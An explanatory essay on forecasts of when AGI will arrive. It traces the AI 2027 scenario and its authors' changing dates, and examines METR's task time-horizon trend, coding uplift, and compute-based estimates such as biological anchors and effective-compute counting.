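| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier | Public access |
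|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes quickly, but struggles with long tasks | 1.5 | Released |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at carrying out experiments, but is weaker at choosing them | 3 | None |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, and much faster | 4 | None |
| June 2027 | Many copies of Agent-3 | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 | A smaller version from July |
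| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 | None |

The multiplier applies only to improvements in methods, which account for about half of normal AI progress in the story. Growth in computing power accounts for the rest. In June 2027, methods improve ten times faster than normal while computing power grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times faster.

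More labor doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress either. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the world's best coders at 30 times human speed. Its methods improve only four times faster, because the company still has limited computing power for experiments and gets less and less from each extra coder. It lacks "research taste", the judgement to pick the right experiments and learn from them.

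The step from Agent-3, a superhuman coder, to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, shows how much the date depends on AI doing the work. AI 2027 estimates that this step would take human researchers about three and a half years without AI's help, so a company with a superhuman coder in March 2027 would reach the next milestone in about September 2030. But the forecast assumes that AI speeds up the work fivefold at the start of the step and 25-fold by the end. The step would take more than eight months at the starting speed and less than two at the final speed. With the speed rising from one to the other, it takes about four months.

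The authors did not expect the story to happen on schedule. It has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, but their medians for this milestone ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their modes from 2027 to 2028. The medians were later than the modes because the forecasts had long tails.

Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway self-improvement was 2027 when the project began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and would have been "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The dates were also conditional. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on superhuman coders, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no catastrophe,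 no serious supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves.

Besides the title, one passage made the story easy to misread. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, and *AI 2027* describes this as "roughly our median guess". The authors apparently meant the speed of the change, since they add that it could happen up to five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily think they meant the year. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 was the year they had thought most likely.

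### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since then and has also changed its milestones. The scenario's superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than the Automated Coder, the milestone the project has used since December 2025, so their dates can't be compared directly. The project defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. Most of the AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

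| When forecast | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

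Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, though these are rough conversions from other forecasts. It was 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. He moved his median away from 2027 about two months before he published a scenario named after that year.

The largest move to later dates came with a new mathematical model. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the model behind the scenario. A comparison using Lifland's estimates breaks down a five-year difference:

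- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.
- About one year came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from other new estimates, including slower progress than expected on one measure of coding ability.

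The first item partly corrected mistakes in the old model. A bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the period between the AIs of the time and the superhuman coder. The model also assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so an AI that doubled the research effort would double the rate of improvement forever. Most of the delay therefore came from fixing the model, and much less from disappointing AI.

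Kokotajlo was not entirely convinced by the new dates, but he mostly deferred to the model. He still intuitively expected events to follow the scenario a year or two late. He thought progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He also had private information that made him expect to move his dates earlier again within a few months.

He did so on 2 April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for the Automated Coder and for AGI about a year and a half earlier. The length of coding tasks that new models could complete had kept growing at its fast recent pace, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Kokotajlo's change was also partly a judgement, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the ability an Automated Coder would need.

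In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. That fairly describes Lifland's change of about half a year, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid 2028 to November 2027. They had added two new ways of estimating the date to their existing one, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him similar answers. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all of them. In a footnote, they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards results they already believed.

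The three colleagues were also much less certain than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder an 80% chance of arriving between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, who had access to the same model, gave a range of June 2027 to October 2070 for the same milestone.

The August post also changed what the dates mean. From then on, the authors were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier posts had been unclear about this, and the authors had made different assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the new forecasts do not account for governments stepping in to slow AI down. Anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely would therefore expect later dates, even if they agree with the authors about the technology.

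On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all said that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more. In August, his median for the Automated Coder, which can replace a research staff's programmers, was January 2030, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the whole staff, should not arrive before that. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher must therefore have moved at least two years earlier in three months.

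The authors' estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Some of them now think AGI is more likely than not to exist by the end of 2027, and others think it is less likely than not. This is still a much stronger claim than they made in April 2025, when they said at most that 2027 was the most likely of many possible years.

The main cause was METR's report on research inside Anthropic. The authors wrote their update quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. Their record gives some reason for caution, because over nine months Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and most of that change had reversed by the following autumn. A forecast that moves this much can still be the best available,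 but its exact date shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

### The reports of a delay to 2034

In January 2026, between the two large revisions, several news outlets reported that the authors had abandoned their prediction. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine *Inc*, said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Both dates are wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team spends April 2027 trying to make Agent-3 trustworthy, and superintelligence arrives that December. In Alexander's summary, AI moves against humanity in 2030 at the earliest.

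In its correction, published on 27 January, the AI Futures Project objected that *Inc*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* had also compared the most likely year (the mode) in the old forecast with a date that the new model produced from median inputs, and had presented the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's. The default used inputs from Lifland, who expected everything to take longer, and was apparently the source of the 2034 date.

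Comparing medians with medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years rather than seven. Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, and the project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. By April the reports were out of date because both men had moved their dates earlier again.

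### What "in a lab" adds

The scenario's dates are for when a company has a system internally. In January 2027 OpenBrain is already using Agent-2 but doesn't release it. The official reason is that Agent-2 is too dangerous, but the company also wants it for its own research. Only the team working on Agent-2, the company's leaders, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to British government testers before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the testers don't learn about Agent-2.

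In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3, which it has had since March. While the public debates that model, the company is two months away from Agent-4.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was testing this model in March 2026 and announced it in April. Because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests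 to a weaker model.

About three months therefore passed between testing and general release. In May, anyone judging the state of AI by generally available models would have underestimated it. They would at least have known that a stronger model existed, because Anthropic had announced it, whereas OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret.

If a company finished an AGI in November 2027 and released it three months later, in February 2028, a forecast of AGI in a lab in 2027 would be right, but a forecast of public AGI that year would be wrong. The faster research moves, the more progress the public doesn't see during such a delay. At OpenBrain's pace in June 2027, three months of research produces about 15 months of progress at the ordinary rate.

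Adding "in a lab" makes an early date easier to believe, since the system doesn't have to be safe enough to sell, cheap enough for customers or approved by a regulator. It also makes the forecast harder to refute, because if no company has announced an AGI by January 2028, a believer can reply that one exists in secret.

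## What do longer AI tasks imply about the date?

Much of the case for an early date rests on one chart from METR, whose report prompted the November revisions. The chart shows how long a software task AI can complete. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If the recent trend continues, AI will complete about half of month-long software tasks by spring 2027 and about half of year-long ones by spring 2028. It is much less clear whether such an AI would be an AGI, or even an Automated Coder.

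### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock. Most are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which suits times that differ by multiples). If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's staff estimate its length.
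2. The AI attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

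The horizon describes a task's difficulty, not the time the AI spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

The curve has a simple formula. If a task takes a person time *t*, the AI's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) found a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives the model a 91% chance on a 15-minute task, 75% on a two-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task.

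These horizons are averages over many tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
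| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 171 to 249). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 131 days (107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

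Part of that speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling times for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, when the same model was measured on the new tasks.

The newest results are from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements by adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a human work week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

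The horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the January set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks beyond a model's reach, a test can't show where the model's limit is. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's David Rein insisted that the description "extremely noisy" was meant literally, Understanding AI reported.

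Horizon estimates also depend on how METR analyzes the data. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the 12-hour figure by 25% to 40%. METR found that most of the reasonable alternative analyses it tried shortened the horizons of recent models.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.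 If it did, the longest tasks would look too short, and that could change the doubling time.

Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes progress in those two years look faster than it was. This cannot explain the rapid growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range. The time horizon doubled about every 100 days in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

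### Extending the trend

To extend the trend, divide the target horizon by the current one, count the doublings needed and multiply by the doubling time:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Suppose, then, that the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview, and that the true figure could have been anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is then 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings away.

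| Horizon in March 2026 | Work-month, doubling every 105 days | Work-year, doubling every 105 days | Work-month, doubling every 7 months | Work-year, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | June 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 | October 2030 |
| 16 hours | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 55 hours | August 2026 | September 2027 | February 2027 | March 2029 |

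The top of the range is more than six times the bottom, but at the faster pace this difference moves the dates by only nine months. Switching from the fast trend to the slow one delays the date when AI reaches work-year tasks by about two years. An AGI date based on the chart therefore depends more on whether the recent pace lasts than on whether today's horizon is 10 hours or 20.

The November results fit the middle row best. If task length had started at 55 hours and doubled every 105 days, it would have reached a work-month by the end of August, but Astra, released in September, managed about a work-week. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, it will reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the fit with the middle row may be partly luck.

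Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in March 2025. If the long-run trend continued, they estimated with 80% confidence that AI would reach tasks that take a person a month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028. They trusted the second estimate less because it relied on only six models, but progress since then has been closer to the faster trend.

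Some forecasts of the time horizon have been too high and others too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was between two and four. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

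### Is the growth itself speeding up?

On an exponential trend, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, but on a superexponential trend each doubling takes less time than the one before, so AI reaches long horizons much sooner.

Kwa and colleagues argue that if AGI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. An AGI that could do everything expert humans can, at a given success rate, could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. This argument doesn't establish when the faster growth would begin.

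Cotra suggests that an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but a year-long software project is largely a collection of shorter jobs. She doubts this division of labor would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

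The original AI 2027 model gave much of its weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that there was too little data to justify the curve, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of how capable current AI was.

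If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes 105 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,050 days. Starting in March 2026, the horizon would become infinite in January 2029. The calculation doesn't use the current horizon, so an AI that started at 16 minutes would reach that point on the same day as one that started at 16 hours.

Lifland replied for the authors. He accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended superexponential growth as a serious possibility, partly for the reason Kwa and colleagues give. His defence answers the objection that the shape is absurd, but it doesn't address the objection that the 10% figure was a guess, and the date depends heavily on that figure.

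The curve in AI 2027 was too steep. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter read it as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released about five weeks after that date, had a horizon of about 70 minutes.

A gentler superexponential curve is harder to rule out. METR compared several shapes using models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is superexponential. Doubling times have shortened since then. But the November figure of 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models released since 2024, though the tasks differ.

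It may take too long for more data to show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. From 16 hours in March 2026, the time horizon would reach 50 hours by early September if it doubled every 105 days, or 52 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. No existing test could distinguish these two results. The horizon would reach a work-year in March 2028 with constant doubling times and in September 2027, six months earlier, with shrinking ones.

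The recent pace might also be temporary. Since 2024, companies have spent much more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by having them practise tasks and rewarding success. Kwa and colleagues thought this could be a one-time gain, though on balance they expected it to speed up the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January results, predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of their computing. The November results show no slowdown yet.

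*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which equal steps mean equal improvements, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. Fithian's result is an example, since the same tenfold increase in hours can be a small improvement or a large one. People can still forecast hours, but the objection matters if they want to use those hours to predict AGI.

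### From long tasks to AGI

There is no agreed horizon at which an AI becomes an AGI, or even an Automated Coder. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo set a much higher threshold for the Automated Coder, an 80% horizon of three years, and lowered it to one year in April 2026.

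With the four-month doubling time he was using, that one judgement brings the milestone about six months closer. Even so, a steady trend from 70 minutes in February 2026 doesn't reach an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours until about September 2029. His median at the time was mid 2028, a date that depends on progress speeding up as well as on the chart.

The reliability required makes a similar difference. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and at 105 days per doubling, a tenfold increase takes almost a year. If AI can do half of month-long tasks in March 2027, it would reach 80% of them in about March 2028. Some jobs need far higher reliability than 80%. The curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this is probably much too low, because occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons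 because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as having a changing environment or a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

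However, AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points over roughly two years. If that holds for real work, messiness delays the dates without changing the trend.

Background knowledge has a similar effect. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some real problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's. If the ratio is the same for longer tasks, measuring against employees would make the dates in the table 8 to 15 months later at the faster pace.

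*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap in data on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR horizons from a general index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough, and some of the gap may again reflect background knowledge. A constant factor of 33 would delay the dates by about 17 months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, which is a much more serious problem for early dates than today's gap.

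Tests that require judgement give some support to Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

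These tests show where models stood in late 2026 but not how fast their judgement is improving. It may improve more slowly than other skills, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI ability was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The same difference can make the chart understate what AI agents can do on some work. Cotra points out that by March 2026 agents had written a C compiler and a web browser from very precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She thought the agents' horizon on such tasks was already above 100 hours.

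### Why the forecasters added other measures

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave two reasons for no longer relying on time horizons alone. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters who disagreed about superexponential growth could also get vastly different dates from the same data.

They added two measures. The first is the leading AI company's annual revenue. They fitted a curve relating it to the ability of the company's models, then guessed what the revenue would be when such a company built an Automated Coder. The second, which they prefer, is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An Automated Coder has to do more for a company than all its human engineers, so they found it easier to guess the uplift it would bring than the horizon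 it would have.

In their simple version, the gain from AI (the uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model, in which progress can also speed up, gives earlier dates.

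With this measure, the uncertain figure is the starting uplift rather than the finishing line. A METR study had found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at about 4 in April, which may well be an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives an Automated Coder in September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

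## What do computing power and investment imply about the date?

Forecasters can also start from the money, chips and research that go into AI. They estimate how much computing power (compute) it would take to build an AGI, then work out when somebody will have that much. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates from such models fell in the 2030s. They thought compute trends had predictive value, but that the influential models lacked independent checks.

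Nobody has built an AGI, so forecasters have based the first estimate on comparisons with the human brain and earlier AI models.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast based on the brain, usually called the "biological anchors" report, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when transformative AI, rather than AGI, will arrive.

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with that of several natural processes, which she called anchors. The smallest is one person growing up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds (about 32 years). The largest is the evolution of every nervous system that has ever existed, at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which mostly combine a model about as powerful as a brain with an estimate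 of how much training it would need.

She then projected the price of compute, the amount a developer would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, meaning methods that need less compute for the same result. For each future year, her model calculates what share of the range of possible requirements a developer could afford. That share is the chance that transformative AI is feasible by that year.

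In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. By early 2026 she was forecasting METR's time horizons, and in March she concluded that she had underestimated AI again.

The simplest form of the human-upbringing anchor, that AGI would arrive once training used as much compute as a human upbringing, has already failed. OpenAI used between 8 and 40 times that much to train GPT-4, which was not an AGI. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the upbringing anchor, so even if developers increased training compute tenfold every year, switching from one anchor to the other would move the date by 17 years.

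### Counting tenfold gains

Aschenbrenner uses earlier AI models as his basis for comparison. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he counts tenfold gains in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. A company with ten times the compute and methods that need a tenth as much for the same result has a hundred times the effective compute.

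He took his figures for raw compute from Epoch AI:

| Model | Year | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, raw compute grew by three and a half to four tenfold steps. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods added one or two more. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected two or three steps from compute and one to three from methods. He settled on about five steps in total, a 100,000-fold increase, which is about as large as the earlier jump.

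In his trends, compute and methods each improve by half a step a year, or about 3.2-fold. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023. Four years later, it uses 100 times as many, 2 × 10²⁷, and its methods get 100 times as much out of each operation. The new model is as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁹ operations and the old methods, a gain of 10,000-fold, or four steps. The fifth step takes until March 2028, so reaching 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 requires slightly faster growth than his trends. If compute stopped growing, each step would take two years instead of one.

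Multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms treats them as independent, but many new methods work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If such methods are common, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case the effect on their figures is small.

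The assumption that five more steps would bring AGI is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner thinks another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student could well produce something like an expert colleague. But effective compute can't be converted into school years. GPT-4 already beat most high-school students in exams, yet it still couldn't do jobs that many of them could.

He fills this gap with a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a model tools or letting it reason before it answers. His chart of effective compute leaves these gains out. AGI could therefore arrive before the fifth step if unhobbling goes well, or still not have arrived after it.

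Aschenbrenner also recognized that companies might run out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and one large copy of the web held about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He expected researchers to find a way around this limit.

### What the newer figures show

On Aschenbrenner's trend, a leading model trained in September 2026 would have used about 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's training data on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic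 progress.

The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the discussion that follows, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that figure. He also halved his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

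Computing power grew from about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 to 10²⁶ in three and a half years, which is only 1.6-fold a year. Algorithmic progress seems to have made up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year, nearly twice Aschenbrenner's figure. Multiplying the two rates gives 9.6-fold a year, almost exactly his tenfold.

| Growth in training compute, per year | Algorithmic progress, per year | Effective compute, per year | 100,000 times GPT-4's |
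|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | March 2028 |
| 1.6-fold | 6-fold | 9.6-fold | April 2028 |
| 3.2-fold | 6-fold | 19-fold | February 2027 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 5-fold | April 2030 |

These dates are for the fifth step, not for AGI. The second row also combines one company's compute with a general estimate of algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. Other developers may therefore be closer to the old trend in compute.

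McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. Anyone who used those guesses to calculate algorithmic progress would have underestimated it, because Claude reached its level of ability with less compute than they assumed.

Some progress doesn't show up in how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower, at 137 to 149. The differences in score come largely from reinforcement learning, which is also part of the answer to Aschenbrenner's worry about text.

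METR estimated that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years, but measures of the models' ability show no comparable acceleration. Researchers disagree about why, so for now a large gain in pretraining is an uncertain guide to how much sooner AGI will come.

Forecasts built on training compute alone are less reliable now, because companies usually keep the figure secret, outsiders have estimated it badly, and it no longer tracks ability closely. A forecaster who expected a certain level of ability only at 10²⁷ operations may have seen it arrive at a tenth of that. Methods such as Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's allow for algorithmic progress, but it now accounts for most of the change in their calculations, and it is harder to project than chip purchases.

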